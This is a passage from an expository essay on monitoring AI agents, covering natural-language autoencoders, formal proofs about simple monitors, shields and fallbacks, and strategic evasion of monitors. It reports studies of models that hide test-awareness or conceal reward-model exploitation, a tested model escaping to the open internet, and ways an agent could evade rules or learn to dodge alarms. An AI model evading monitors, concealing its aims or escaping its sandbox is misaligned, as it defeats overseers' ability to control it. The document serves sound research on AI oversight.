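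*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) studied how people review single flags, though in a distant field. Neural judges flagged possible faults in AI-made video advertisements, and reviewers accepted or rejected each flag. The reviewers were selective, accepting 75% of the flags about products but rejecting 153 of 187 about pronunciation. They may still have accepted some false flags, since only 46% of the product judge's flags were correct on a separate set that people had labelled without seeing the flags. However, the advertisements in the main round probably had more faults, so more of the flags there would have been correct. The flags also influenced what people noticed. One reviewer marked far fewer scenes than a colleague when the flags were hidden, but nearly as many as the other reviewers when they were visible.

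The apartment experiments did not test whether auditing the formula would help participants find its faults, because nobody asked them to look for any. When the researchers designed the test, they saw from the formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They invented an apartment to exploit this, and they write that doing so would have been harder with a black box. Reading the formula therefore helped experts find the fault in advance, but it made laypeople worse at noticing the fault's effect on a particular apartment.

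Participants in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) do a task closer to an audit. They work with a model of bicycle demand trained on incomplete data and have to identify the ranges in which it performs poorly. But the study compares ways of helping people with explanations, so it doesn't show whether a readable model is easier to audit than an opaque one. Direct evidence on monitors for AI agents is even scarcer, and nobody has tested whether people understand GateWatch's rules.

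### Describing a network instead of simplifying it

Another approach is to keep the opaque network and have a second network describe its activations in prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present Anthropic's version. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study:

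1. The *verbaliser* receives one list of activations, **h**, and writes a short text about it.
2. The *reconstructor* receives only the text and produces a new list, **ĥ**.
3. Training adjusts both models to make the squared distance between **h** and **ĥ** as small as possible.

The text has to carry information about the activations, or the reconstructor couldn't rebuild them. The researchers measure its success by the share of variance explained,

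1 − (average squared distance from **h** to **ĥ**) / (average squared distance from **h** to the mean activations).

A reconstructor that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The score does not reward text for being true or even readable. The team therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude. In some early runs without this step, the text became garbled while the score rose.

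Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered an English question in another language, such as Russian. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, which suggested that the model had inferred that the user spoke Russian. This led the team to faulty training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

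The descriptions also suggested that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested without writing this. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the researchers found signs of suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned it. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4%. The rate in tests tended to fall when the researchers made them more realistic, as expected if the descriptions reflected real suspicion. However, nobody can directly check what the model believed.

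In another test, a language model acted as the auditor and investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. With the descriptions, the auditor could identify the root cause even without access to the training data. Features from a sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help. But the descriptions didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that the auditor found, and the test doesn't show how well a person would have done.

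Many specific claims in the descriptions are false. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust general themes more than details, to look for claims that recur across several tokens, and to check important findings by other means. Each description also takes about 500 tokens to write, so the method is impractical for every token of a long session and more useful for investigating a model than for checking every email.

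### Can a reader reject a false description?

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that a good reconstruction score can't guarantee that a reader will understand the text correctly. If the verbaliser swapped "inside" and "outside" and the reconstructor swapped them back, the reconstruction would be just as good, but a reader would think that the payroll file had stayed inside the company. The paper also cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which an autoencoder was first trained on implausible descriptions. Its reconstruction score was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard autoencoder, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one.

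Denamganaï then tested how useful the descriptions are for telling true accounts of a conversation from false ones. Qwen2.5-7B processed 96 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of people's chats with ChatGPT, to produce the activations. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and up to eight false ones that changed one or two claims, such as "trademark" to "copyright". Another language model read a description of the activations at one token near the end of the conversation and picked the account that best fitted the description. The score is the share of false accounts that rank below the true one, with ties counting as half.

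Some false accounts sound wrong even without evidence, so Denamganaï repeated the test with a description from a different conversation. This gave a baseline of 0.563, while the right description gave 0.615. The gain is

(0.615 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563) ≈ 12%

of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score. For Gemma-3-12B it was about 25%. When the same reader had the transcript instead, the gain was nearly 100%. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation the activations came from. When the false accounts described other conversations, the score for Qwen was 0.857. A reader can therefore learn the general subject from a description but will often fail to reject a false detail.

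The test is harsh in one respect, because the reader had a description from only one token and couldn't look for claims that recur across tokens. It also used programs in place of human readers. Every question could already be answered from the transcript, so nobody would need the activations.

A second experiment tested whether a hint had changed a model's answer, which the transcript couldn't settle. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. The hint had changed the answer in half of the cases, and in the other half it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. A linear probe on the activations could partly tell the two apart, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.72 on two question sets for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. Programs that read the descriptions gained at most 8%. None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630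 for Gemma mentioned a hint.

A reader can therefore conclude more from an omission in a readable rule than from one in a readable description. If a tree doesn't use the time an email was sent, changing only that time can't change the tree's output. But the hint changed 194 of Qwen's answers, and someone who read only the descriptions wouldn't have known there was a hint.

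## What can be proved about a simple monitor, and about the system it guards?

A tree can't respond to a feature it never uses. This small proof holds for every email the agent could send, whereas a test covers only the emails someone tried. It also differs from a certificate of optimality, which uses the log to compare a tree with its alternatives, and from LeBet's guarantee, which limits an error rate on runs like the logged ones.

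The company wants to prove that the payroll won't leak. Proving things about the monitor is much easier, but how much those proofs help depends on everything between the monitor and a leak.

### Checking a tree leaf by leaf

Suppose a tree first asks whether an email has more than five outside recipients. If so, it asks whether the agent has opened more than two restricted files in the session, and raises the alarm if it has. Each leaf covers a box, meaning a range of values for each feature:

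| Leaf | Outside recipients | Restricted files opened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 or fewer | Any number | Pass |
| B | More than 5 | 2 or fewer | Pass |
| C | More than 5 | More than 2 | Alarm |

The company's policy might require an alarm for any email to more than 20 outsiders in a session with more than three restricted files. To prove that the tree complies, we only need to check the leaves that let emails pass. Leaf A receives only emails to five or fewer outsiders, and leaf B receives only emails from sessions with two or fewer restricted files, so no email covered by the policy can reach either. If the policy instead covered sessions with one or more restricted files, the proof would fail at leaf B and the check would produce a counterexample, such as an email to 21 outsiders in a session with one restricted file.

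The boxes also show how much an email would have to change to get a different verdict. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compute this exactly in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* by measuring the distance from the input to every box with the opposite verdict and taking the smallest. An email to nine outsiders after four restricted files raises the alarm. It would need four fewer recipients to reach leaf A or two fewer files to reach leaf B, so the alarm still goes off if each feature changes by less than two. The computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

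### The safety margin of a linear rule

A linear rule has no leaves to list, but one formula gives the distance from any input to the point where the verdict changes. If the score is **w**·**x** + b and the alarm sounds at zero or above, the distance is

|**w**·**x** + b| / ‖**w**‖,

where ‖**w**‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

With weights **w** = (3, 4) and b = −5, the input **x** = (3, 1) has a score of 9 + 4 − 5 = 8. Since ‖**w**‖ = √(9 + 16) = 5, the margin is 8/5 = 1.6. A change **δ** in the input changes the score by **w**·**δ**, which is at most five times the length of **δ**, so no change shorter than 1.6 can bring the score down to zero. The shortest change that does moves the input in the direction opposite to **w**, to (2.04, −0.28).

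The margin depends on how we measure change. If we limit how far each feature may move separately, it becomes 8/(3 + 4), or about 1.14 per feature. The formula can also be too cautious. If the features count outside recipients and restricted files, it allows for an email with −0.28 files, which cannot exist. The nearest real email that passes has one outside recipient and no restricted files, at a distance of about 2.24. Lowering the alarm threshold widens the margin around harmful emails but causes more false alarms.

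### Why ensembles and networks are harder

An ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees, so its verdict depends on a combination of leaves, one from each tree. Twenty trees with eight leaves each have about 10¹⁸ combinations. Chen, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier proofs that finding the smallest input change that flips a verdict is NP-complete for both tree ensembles and ReLU networks, whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Roughly, this means a proposed change is quick to check, but every known method for finding one or ruling it out takes exponentially long in the worst case.

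The worst case is often avoidable. Many combinations of leaves are impossible because their boxes don't overlap, and if every pair of boxes in a combination overlaps, they all share a region. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used this to speed up the search. On an ensemble of 200 trees for recognising handwritten digits, they verified 78% of test images against changes of up to 0.2 in every pixel, taking 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for an older method. Designers can also restrict the ensemble from the start. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) describes a restricted type, called large-spread, for which verification takes little longer than reading through the trees.

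### Questions about a single verdict

When an alarm goes off, a reviewer may want to know more than how close the email was to passing. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is for a computer to answer several such questions about different kinds of model. As an example, take the email monitor that gives 2 points for an outside recipient, 2 for a restricted attachment and 1 for night-time, and raises an alarm at 3. Suppose it flags an email with a restricted attachment, sent to an outsider during the day.

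- *Minimum change:* how few answers would have to change to reverse the verdict? Here one is enough, since removing the attachment lowers the score from 4 to 2.
- *Sufficient reason:* which answers guarantee the verdict, whatever the others are? The outside recipient and the attachment do, because together they score 4 at any hour.
- *Counting:* if we fix some answers, how many combinations of the rest raise the alarm? With an outside recipient, three of the four do.

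All the models in the comparison take yes/no inputs. "Easy" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size:

| Question | Decision diagrams, which include trees | Linear rules | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the minimum change | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | Easy | Easy | As hard as proving that no counterexample exists |
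| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Easy | Harder still, under standard assumptions |
| Count the combinations that raise the alarm | Easy | As hard as for networks | Hard |

Neither trees nor linear rules are easier to analyze in every respect. Counting the inputs that raise an alarm is easy for a tree, because a leaf reached after d questions covers 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, and a computer can add up these counts for the alarm leaves. For linear rules, counting is hard when the weights can be very large. If the weights are small whole numbers, as in a points table, a computer can keep a running tally of how many combinations reach each total.

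These results concern how the amount of computation grows with the size of the problem, so they matter little for a monitor with ten yes/no inputs, where a computer can try all 1,024 combinations. Barceló and colleagues also don't claim that computational difficulty is the right definition of interpretability.

An explanation that a computer finds quickly may still be too long to be useful. Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025), in *Interpretable DNFs*, point out that linear classifiers and rule lists may need explanations that grow in proportion to the number of features. If a rule raises the alarm when at least 51 of 101 warning signs are present, any explanation of an alarm must mention at least 51 signs. In a long rule list, explaining a default verdict may require a separate reason why each earlier rule didn't apply. Explaining a verdict from a decision tree of depth four never takes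 more than four facts.

Cooper and colleagues also prove that if every verdict of a yes/no classifier has an explanation of at most k facts, the whole classifier can be written as at most kᵏ rules of k conditions each. For k = 3, that is at most 27 rules, however many features there are. A company that requires a short explanation for every verdict can therefore use only classifiers that could be written as a fairly short set of rules.

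### What network verifiers can do now

Some properties of neural networks can be proved. Most leading verifiers calculate limits on what each unit can output, and split the problem into cases when those limits are too loose. For example, a network might have one unit, h = max(0, x), and output h − x + 0.5. We want to prove that the output is positive for every x between −1 and 1. Taken separately, h lies between 0 and 1 and −x lies between −1 and 1, so these limits only show that the output is at least −0.5. Splitting at zero completes the proof. When x is at least 0, h equals x and the output is exactly 0.5. When x is negative, h is 0 and the output is above 0.5. This proof needed two cases for one unit, so a network with 40 units that need splitting could require 2⁴⁰ cases, or about a trillion.

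Good verifiers avoid most of these cases. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, settled 3,108. The year before, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 problems from a smaller collection, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

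One set of problems concerns small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. These networks have five inputs and 300 neurons. Some proofs about them originally took days, but the 2026 competition allowed about two minutes for each. A neural monitor with a dozen plain inputs, such as the number of recipients, would be similar in size, so a company might well be able to prove useful things about it, and not only about a simple monitor.

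The difficulty of verifying a network depends on its design as well as its size. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but the image classifiers that used transformers, the design behind language models, had at most 76,000. A language model with 8 billion parameters has more than 100,000 times as many. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that formal methods for verifying language models so far work only on small networks, but predicts that progress will make it possible to prove individual properties of much larger models.

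Even at moderate sizes, making a system easier to verify can reduce its accuracy, and proofs can take a long time. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. One classified 57.2% of test images correctly, but the verifier could confirm for only 35.5% that the classification would stay correct after small changes to the pixels. Across all six, about 5% of 60,000 checks were still undecided after 1,000 seconds. Verifiers also have bugs. The fourth-placed program in the competition gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers, and the winner gave one. By contrast, a person can check a proof about a tree with three leaves by hand.

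### Where the proof for a probe stops

A linear probe's margin can be computed exactly, like that of any linear rule, but it is a distance in activation space, and attackers and typing errors change the text. The text passes through many layers of the agent's network before it produces the activations the probe reads, and nobody has proved how far a change in the text can move those activations.

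Measurements suggest that small edits can move them a long way. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, David and colleagues found that replacing a final question mark with a slash rotated the activations at the end of the message by 26.4 degrees on average. Rotation barely changes the length R of the activation list, so an angle θ moves it by

2R sin(θ/2),

which here is about 0.46R. For a probe with b = 0, the margin is R cos φ, where φ is the angle between the activations and the weights. At 70 degrees the margin is 0.34R, so the margin proof doesn't cover this one-character edit. The verdict may still survive, because most of the movement could run parallel to the boundary, but only a test can show whether it does.

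For one message and a short list of edits, testing every case can serve as a proof. If a message has 1,000 characters and each key has five neighbours, there are 5,000 possible single slips, and the company could run the network on all of them. Three slips allow about 20 billion combinations, and an attacker could also rewrite the whole message.

A small neural filter that works on sentence embeddings (lists of numbers produced by a language model) has the same gap. One set of competition problems includes filters with about 4,000 parameters, such as one that recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The verifier has to prove that the filter gives the right answer throughout a box that contains the embeddings of a sentence and its rewordings. *NLP Verification* (2024) warns that the box may also contain sentences that mean something else, which the filter would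 then provably get wrong. People can't easily check for this, because no method turns a point in the box back into a sentence.

Rules about actions avoid most of this gap. If a rule blocks emails to outside addresses and ordinary code reads the address from the tool call, the proof covers the email that the agent is about to send. This advantage disappears if the rule relies on a language model to judge one of its conditions. According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a system called ShieldAgent does this for some conditions. No proof covers the model's answers, though the logic that combines them may be flawless.

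### How a shield works

A proof that a monitor flags what it should doesn't keep the system safe if the alarm comes too late to act on. A shield deals with this by blocking actions before they make harm unavoidable. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build one as follows:

1. Write the safety rule in a formal language that can express order and time, such as "once open, the valve stays open for three seconds".
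2. Build a simplified model of the environment, including everything that might happen after each action.
3. Mark every state that breaks the rule as lost.
4. Mark a state as lost if every available action might lead to a lost state, and repeat until there is nothing more to mark.
5. While the agent runs, block any action that might lead to a lost state.

Suppose a robot moves one square at a time on this grid and must never enter the pit. On a belt square, the robot moves right whatever it tries to do.

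| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Start | Floor | Floor | Goal |
| **2** | Floor | Belt | Belt | Pit |

The pit, D2, is lost. C2 is lost because its belt carries the robot into the pit, and B2 is lost because its belt leads to C2. A2 is safe because the robot can still go back up, and the whole top row is safe too. The shield blocks moving right from A2 and moving down from B1, C1 or D1, and allows every other move. A monitor that checked only whether the next square was the pit would let the robot step onto the belt at B2, and the belts would then carry it into the pit despite any later alarm.

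The robot starts in a safe square. Every safe square has at least one permitted move, and every permitted move leads to another safe square, so the robot never reaches the pit. This proof holds however the robot chooses its moves, whether it uses a network with billions of parameters or a pair of dice. This is the strongest argument for simple guards around opaque systems, because it removes the need to verify the network.

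The proof depends on the map. If C1 has an unmarked belt that runs down, the robot will end up in the pit even though it follows every instruction. Alshiekh and colleagues state that their construction guarantees nothing once the environment does something the model excludes. The shield also needs correct information about the current state. In their tests on the submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield got the oxygen level directly from the game's simulator. A real vehicle might need a neural network to recognise its surroundings, and if the network misreads them, a correct plan can still end in a crash.

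Uncertainty about the environment makes the shield more cautious. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that designers rarely know the probabilities that most shields assume. Their shield uses a range of probabilities instead and guarantees a chosen level of safety in the worst case. Suppose a robot has to take five steps beside a pit, with a 1% to 3% chance of slipping in at each step. Its chance of getting past safely is between 86% and 95%. If the required level is 90%, the shield has to forbid the route, even though the route may be safe enough.

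### Handing over to a safe fallback

A shield replaces individual actions, while the Simplex design hands all control to a backup controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple backup that can keep the system safe, and a monitor that decides when to switch. Engineers originally used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup only has to keep the system safe, not do the same job, so it can be far simpler than the controller it replaces.

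Suppose a neural network steers a warehouse cart with a top speed of 4 metres per second, and the fallback is a brake that slows it by 2 metres per second every second. The cart needs up to 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the distance to the wall ten times a second, the cart can travel up to 0.4 metres between checks. The monitor therefore applies the brake at the first check that shows less than 4.4 metres. At the previous check the cart was at least 4.4 metres away, so it still has at least the 4 metres it needs to stop.

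On a wet floor, the brake may slow the cart only half as quickly. The cart would then need 8 metres to stop, and under the same rule it would hit the wall. The company could raise the limit to 8.4 metres, but the cart would then brake too early on dry days. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the main constraint on the design is that the switching rule depends on how well the engineers know the states from which the fallback can recover.

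For an office assistant, the obvious fallback is to stop and ask a person. Stopping before the email goes out protects the payroll, but stopping isn't always safe. If the agent deletes the old ledger before it saves the new one, stopping in between leaves the company with no ledger. A shield that plans ahead would block the deletion until the new copy exists. The designer has to include this dependency in the model of the environment, and an office has many more such dependencies than a warehouse corridor.

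### Proofs about an agent's sequence of calls

Several recent systems apply formal rules to a language-model agent's whole sequence of calls, such as a ban on outside email after the agent has opened a restricted file. *VIGIL* (2026) translates such rules and the record of calls so far into a logical formula. A solver then checks whether the run complies and, if it doesn't, identifies the call that broke the rule. Checking a finite record is easier than proving something about all possible future runs, because the record has only finitely many cases to check.

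*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each call while the model is still writing it. If the call would break a rule, the model backs up and tries another. In the paper's tests, the same agents followed the rules 100% of the time with Agent-C, 82.27% with AgentSpec, and 73.8% with another guardrail, DynaGuard. Without any guardrail, agents built on leading commercial models followed the rules 80.56% of the time on average.

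The 100% measures compliance with the written rules, not whether the rules are right or whether every action passes through the checker. If an agent can write and run a program, that program might send an email without calling the email tool, and even a perfect rule about the tool would never apply. The company therefore needs a separate argument that no other route exists, usually based on restrictions on the network and the operating system. It can't assume this, because one of the models that AISI tested reached the open internet by running its code on an outside service.

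*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* presents FORGE, a system whose rules can refer to how one event depended on earlier ones, including events caused by other agents. These rules are meant to catch leaks in which each step is permitted. FORGE could in principle trace a salary from the payroll to a summary and from the summary to a newsletter, but only if the system recorded both dependencies correctly.

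### What shields cost

Shields might be expected to make agents worse at their jobs, because they remove options. In Alshiekh and colleagues' simulations, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones:

| Test | Safety rule | Result with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | Don't crash, and don't stay on a bomb for more than two steps | No violations, and faster learning |
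| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid | Don't hit walls or a moving opponent | No violations, but only one version found the best route |
| Car driving round a block | Don't hit a wall | No crashes, and faster learning |
| *Seaquest* | Surface before the oxygen runs out, and not too early without divers | No violations, and about the same score |
| Water tank | Never overflow or run dry, and don't switch the valve too often | Best strategy found sooner |

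An agent can learn faster with a shield because it wastes less time on disasters. The water tank also shows how far a shield has to look ahead. The tank holds 100 litres, up to 2 litres can flow in each second, and an open valve must stay open for three seconds. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, before there is any overflow to detect.

How the shield interacts with the learning agent affects the result. On the larger grid, the agent found the best route when it ranked three moves and the shield took the first safe one, without penalizing the agent for the moves it rejected. Agents that could propose only one move, or that received penalties, found worse routes. The shield also has to stay on after training, because the agent may never learn to avoid the blocked moves by itself.

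These tests gave the method favourable conditions. The researchers had an exact model of the environment for both grids, and the shields took at most two seconds to compute. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield blocks an action only when some environment that fits the model could otherwise lead to a violation. A less precise model fits more environments, so the shield blocks more actions. Results for language-model agents are mixed. In almost all cases, Agent-C increased the rate at which agents completed tasks within the rules, but AgentSpec's rules prevented the robot arm from completing some safe tasks.

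### Harms that resist a formal rule

A shield needs a definition of harm that a program can check, such as "the robot is in square D2" or "the recipient's address is outside the company". Deception is much harder to define this way. A natural attempt would be "the agent never tries to make a reader believe something that the agent takes to be false". Checking this would require information that a log of tool calls doesn't contain: what the agent takes to be true, what the reader will conclude from the email, and what the agent is trying to achieve.

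The company could substitute a rule it can check, such as requiring every figure in a financial summary to match the ledger. It could then prove that no summary with a false profit figure goes out, but not that the summaries are honest. The more precisely the company defines the rule, the more forms of deception it leaves out.

Another option is to have a language model judge whether each email is misleading, with a gate that blocks those it flags. The company could prove that no flagged email ever leaves, but if the judge misses 10% of misleading emails, the gate lets those through. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) accepts this limit in its design, which has AI systems vote on proposed changes to cloud infrastructure. A gate strictly enforces the voting procedure, but the assurance that a change is sensible is probabilistic and depends on how well calibrated the judges are.

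Formal rules can still limit the damage that a lie does. Suppose the agent persuades the finance director to approve a payment to a fraudulent supplier. No shield can prove that the agent's message was honest, but a shield can refuse any payment above €10,000 to an account less than 30 days old, whoever approved it. The company can enforce that rule without knowing whether the agent lied, as long as the amount is correct, the account's age is reliable and every payment goes through the shield.

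## Are simple monitors easier to evade?

Evading a monitor means changing an input or a behaviour so that the monitor no longer flags it, but the harm remains. For example, if a shield refuses payments above €10,000 to new accounts, a fraudulent supplier can evade it by asking for €9,900. The main worry about readable monitors is that an adversary who reads a short rule can see exactly what to change.

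People with this worry are confusing simple monitors with public ones. A monitor is simple if a person could read its whole rule, and public if the adversary has seen it. A company can let only its security team see a three-leaf decision tree, while anyone can download and study Llama Guard, Meta's neural monitor. A secret simple monitor might still be easier to evade than a secret neural one, because it checks fewer things and there are fewer possible rules to guess.

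### Who is trying to get past the monitor

An outside user might send the agent a malicious request or plant an instruction in a file it will read. They can try many versions and keep the ones that work, but they usually have to guess what the monitor checks.

A policy that has detected the monitoring may get only one attempt to evade it before someone switches the policy off. But the policy runs inside the company, where it may come across the monitor's code or a memo about the monitor, and it chooses every action that the monitor checks.

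Evasion can also arise without intent. If a company penalises its agent for every alarm during training, the training favours any behaviour that raises fewer alarms, whether it is good behaviour or harmful behaviour that the monitor misses.

### A game between the designer and the sender

Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a school might use the number of books to choose its students. Parents could then buy an attic full of unread books. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, use this example to introduce a game with two moves:

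1. The designer publishes a classifier f, which gives +1 to anyone it accepts and −1 to anyone it rejects.
2. Each person has true features x but can present other features y, and chooses the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y), where c(x, y) is the cost of changing x into y.

Going from rejection to acceptance raises a person's payoff by 2, so people change their features whenever they can get accepted by a change that lowers their payoff by less than 2. The designer wants as many people as possible to get the decision that is correct for their original features. The best classifier is therefore the one that makes the most correct decisions after people have responded to it, which may not be the one that fits the log best.

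For a monitor, acceptance means letting an email through. Suppose the monitor gives each email a danger score and flags those above 2. Harmless emails score 0 on average and harmful ones 3, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If lowering the score takes a sender 2 units of effort per point, and getting an email through is worth 2 units, then it is worth lowering the score by up to one point to get the email through.

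| Who adapts | Threshold | Harmful emails detected | Harmless emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 84% | 2.3% |
| Harmful senders only | 2 | 50% | 2.3% |
| Harmful senders only | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| All senders | 1 | 84% | 2.3% |

Lowering a harmful email's score by one point cuts its chance of detection from 84% to 50%. The company can restore detection by lowering the threshold to 1, but then it flags 16% of harmless emails. If one email in 10,000 is harmful, the share of alarms that are real falls from about one in 270 to about one in 1,900. AUROC again reflects little of the damage, since it falls only from 0.98 to 0.92 if every harmful sender lowers the score by a point.

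The last row is closest to Hardt and colleagues' model, in which harmless people respond too. Senders of harmless emails with scores between 1 and 2 make small changes to get below the new threshold. The monitor then performs as well as it did at the start, but these senders have to change about 136,000 emails in every million.

The example would work the same way for a neural monitor. Evasion depends on how far an adversary can lower the score, which depends on the features. If each point were twice as hard to remove, harmful senders would lower their scores by only half a point, and detection at the original threshold would fall to 69% instead of 50%. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spam message with a link to malware. The spammer can remove the link, but then the message no longer serves its purpose.

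An agent's actions differ in the same way. A rule that searches file names for "payroll" is easy to evade, because the agent can rename the file and still send it. A rule about outside recipients is hard to evade by email, even if the company publishes it, because an agent that drops the outside recipient can no longer email the file to an outsider. The €10,000 payment limit falls in between. A fraudster can still steal €9,900, and can repeat the theft unless another rule limits the total.

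Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little and the method's assumptions about the effort gaming takes were only roughly right. Blends of the two classifiers often balanced accuracy and resistance to gaming well.

Finding the best rule is easy for some kinds of cost and very hard for others. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for costs like those in the book example, where going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra books. For costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that even a locally best rule is hard to find. These are worst-case results for designers who may choose any classifier. A company that only chooses a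 threshold or a very small tree has far fewer candidates to compare.

### Training a monitor to expect changes

Robust training brings the adversary's response into the fitting of the model. The designer specifies how far each feature can change, and the training program looks for the model with the fewest errors when every case changes in the worst allowed way:

minimise, over models, the average over cases of (the largest error over all allowed changes).

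For neural networks, this usually means searching for bad changes repeatedly during training. For trees, Vos and Verwer (2021) show in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* that the program only has to work out which leaves a case could reach, because every change that keeps the case in the same leaf gives the same verdict. If any of those leaves has the wrong verdict, the case counts as an error. Training then becomes a single search, which a standard solver can complete with proof that the tree is the best of its depth.

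Suppose a log has four harmless emails, with 1, 2, 3 and 6 outside recipients, and three harmful ones, with 9, 10 and 11. An ordinary tree might flag emails with more than seven outside recipients, which classifies all seven emails correctly. If a sender can drop up to four recipients, the harmful emails can have 5, 6 and 7, and the tree misses all three. A robust tree flags emails with more than four. It wrongly flags the harmless email with six recipients, but it still catches all three harmful ones after the change. The robust tree's accuracy is 6/7 on the original log, compared with 7/7 for the ordinary tree, and 6/7 against this adversary, compared with 4/7.

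No other model that uses only the number of recipients could do better against this adversary. The harmless email with six recipients and the harmful one with nine can both end up with five, and any such model must treat them alike. Vos and Verwer use such pairs to calculate the highest accuracy that any model, including a neural network, could reach after the allowed changes. On the training data of some of their eight datasets, optimal trees with only one or two questions per path came close to this maximum. In those cases the features limit accuracy, so replacing the tree with a network would gain almost nothing.

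The method is slow, and for most datasets it could prove trees optimal only up to depth two. But a fast greedy method for robust training usually produced trees within 5% of the best robust accuracy. The ceiling also helps a company decide whether a monitor is worth building. On a dataset about blood donors, changes of a tenth of each feature's range made it impossible to beat a model that always gives the more common verdict.

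A linear rule needs a similar correction. If an adversary can move the features by a distance η in any direction, the score can fall by up to η‖**w**‖, where ‖**w**‖ is the length of the weight list, as in the margin formula. Robust training subtracts this worst-case fall from the scores of harmful cases and adds it to those of harmless ones before counting errors, which favours smaller weights. It also moves weight away from features that are easier to change than others. In the points table for emails, an agent can avoid the night-time point by waiting until morning, so robust training would put little weight on the time.

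All of these methods usually reduce accuracy on unchanged data. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) describes this loss as a known trade-off and notes that robust training also takes longer. The paper compares several methods for training groups of trees on six datasets, including ones on malware and credit card fraud. Some methods couldn't finish the larger datasets within 48 hours. Methods that trained accurate models quickly tended to produce models that were slow to verify, so a company that needs a proof of robustness has to allow time for both training and verification.

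*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) also found that robustness lowers accuracy and raises the false positive rate. The loss was smaller when training took account of how hard each feature is for an attacker to change, instead of assuming that every feature could change by the same amount. With realistic estimates of that difficulty, the ensembles could also better withstand attackers who take it into account. A company can get such estimates by asking its security staff which changes would make a leak fail and which would make no difference. Staff can answer this for a readable feature such as "recipient outside the company", but hardly for an activation inside a neural network.

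### Whether a shorter rule breaks more easily

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove that short rule lists are fragile. If each rule tests a single condition, changing one feature can make any case match the first rule, whatever the later rules are. If the first rule is an exemption, such as "if the email goes to the finance director, let it pass", one change is enough to get any harmful email through. Rules with more conditions take more changes to match, but still only a few in a list short enough to read.

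This is a good reason not to start a monitor with an exemption. If the first rule raises an alarm instead, the same single change produces a false alarm rather than a miss, and a harmful email can pass only by avoiding every alarm rule that applies to it. The theorem also treats all changes as equally possible. An agent that redirects the payroll file to the finance director satisfies the exemption, but it also sends the file to someone who is allowed to see it.

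The proof doesn't show that more complex models are harder to evade. Among models that use the same columns, there is little evidence that simplicity makes evasion easier, and some evidence that it makes evasion harder. Gerlach and colleagues measured how large a change it took to make ordinary random forests misclassify 10% of the cases they had classified correctly. Forests with deeper trees tended to fail after smaller changes on three larger or more complex datasets, but depth made no clear difference on a small one. A deeper tree has more boundaries, so a typical case is probably closer to one of them.

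### What happened to the probes on Gemini

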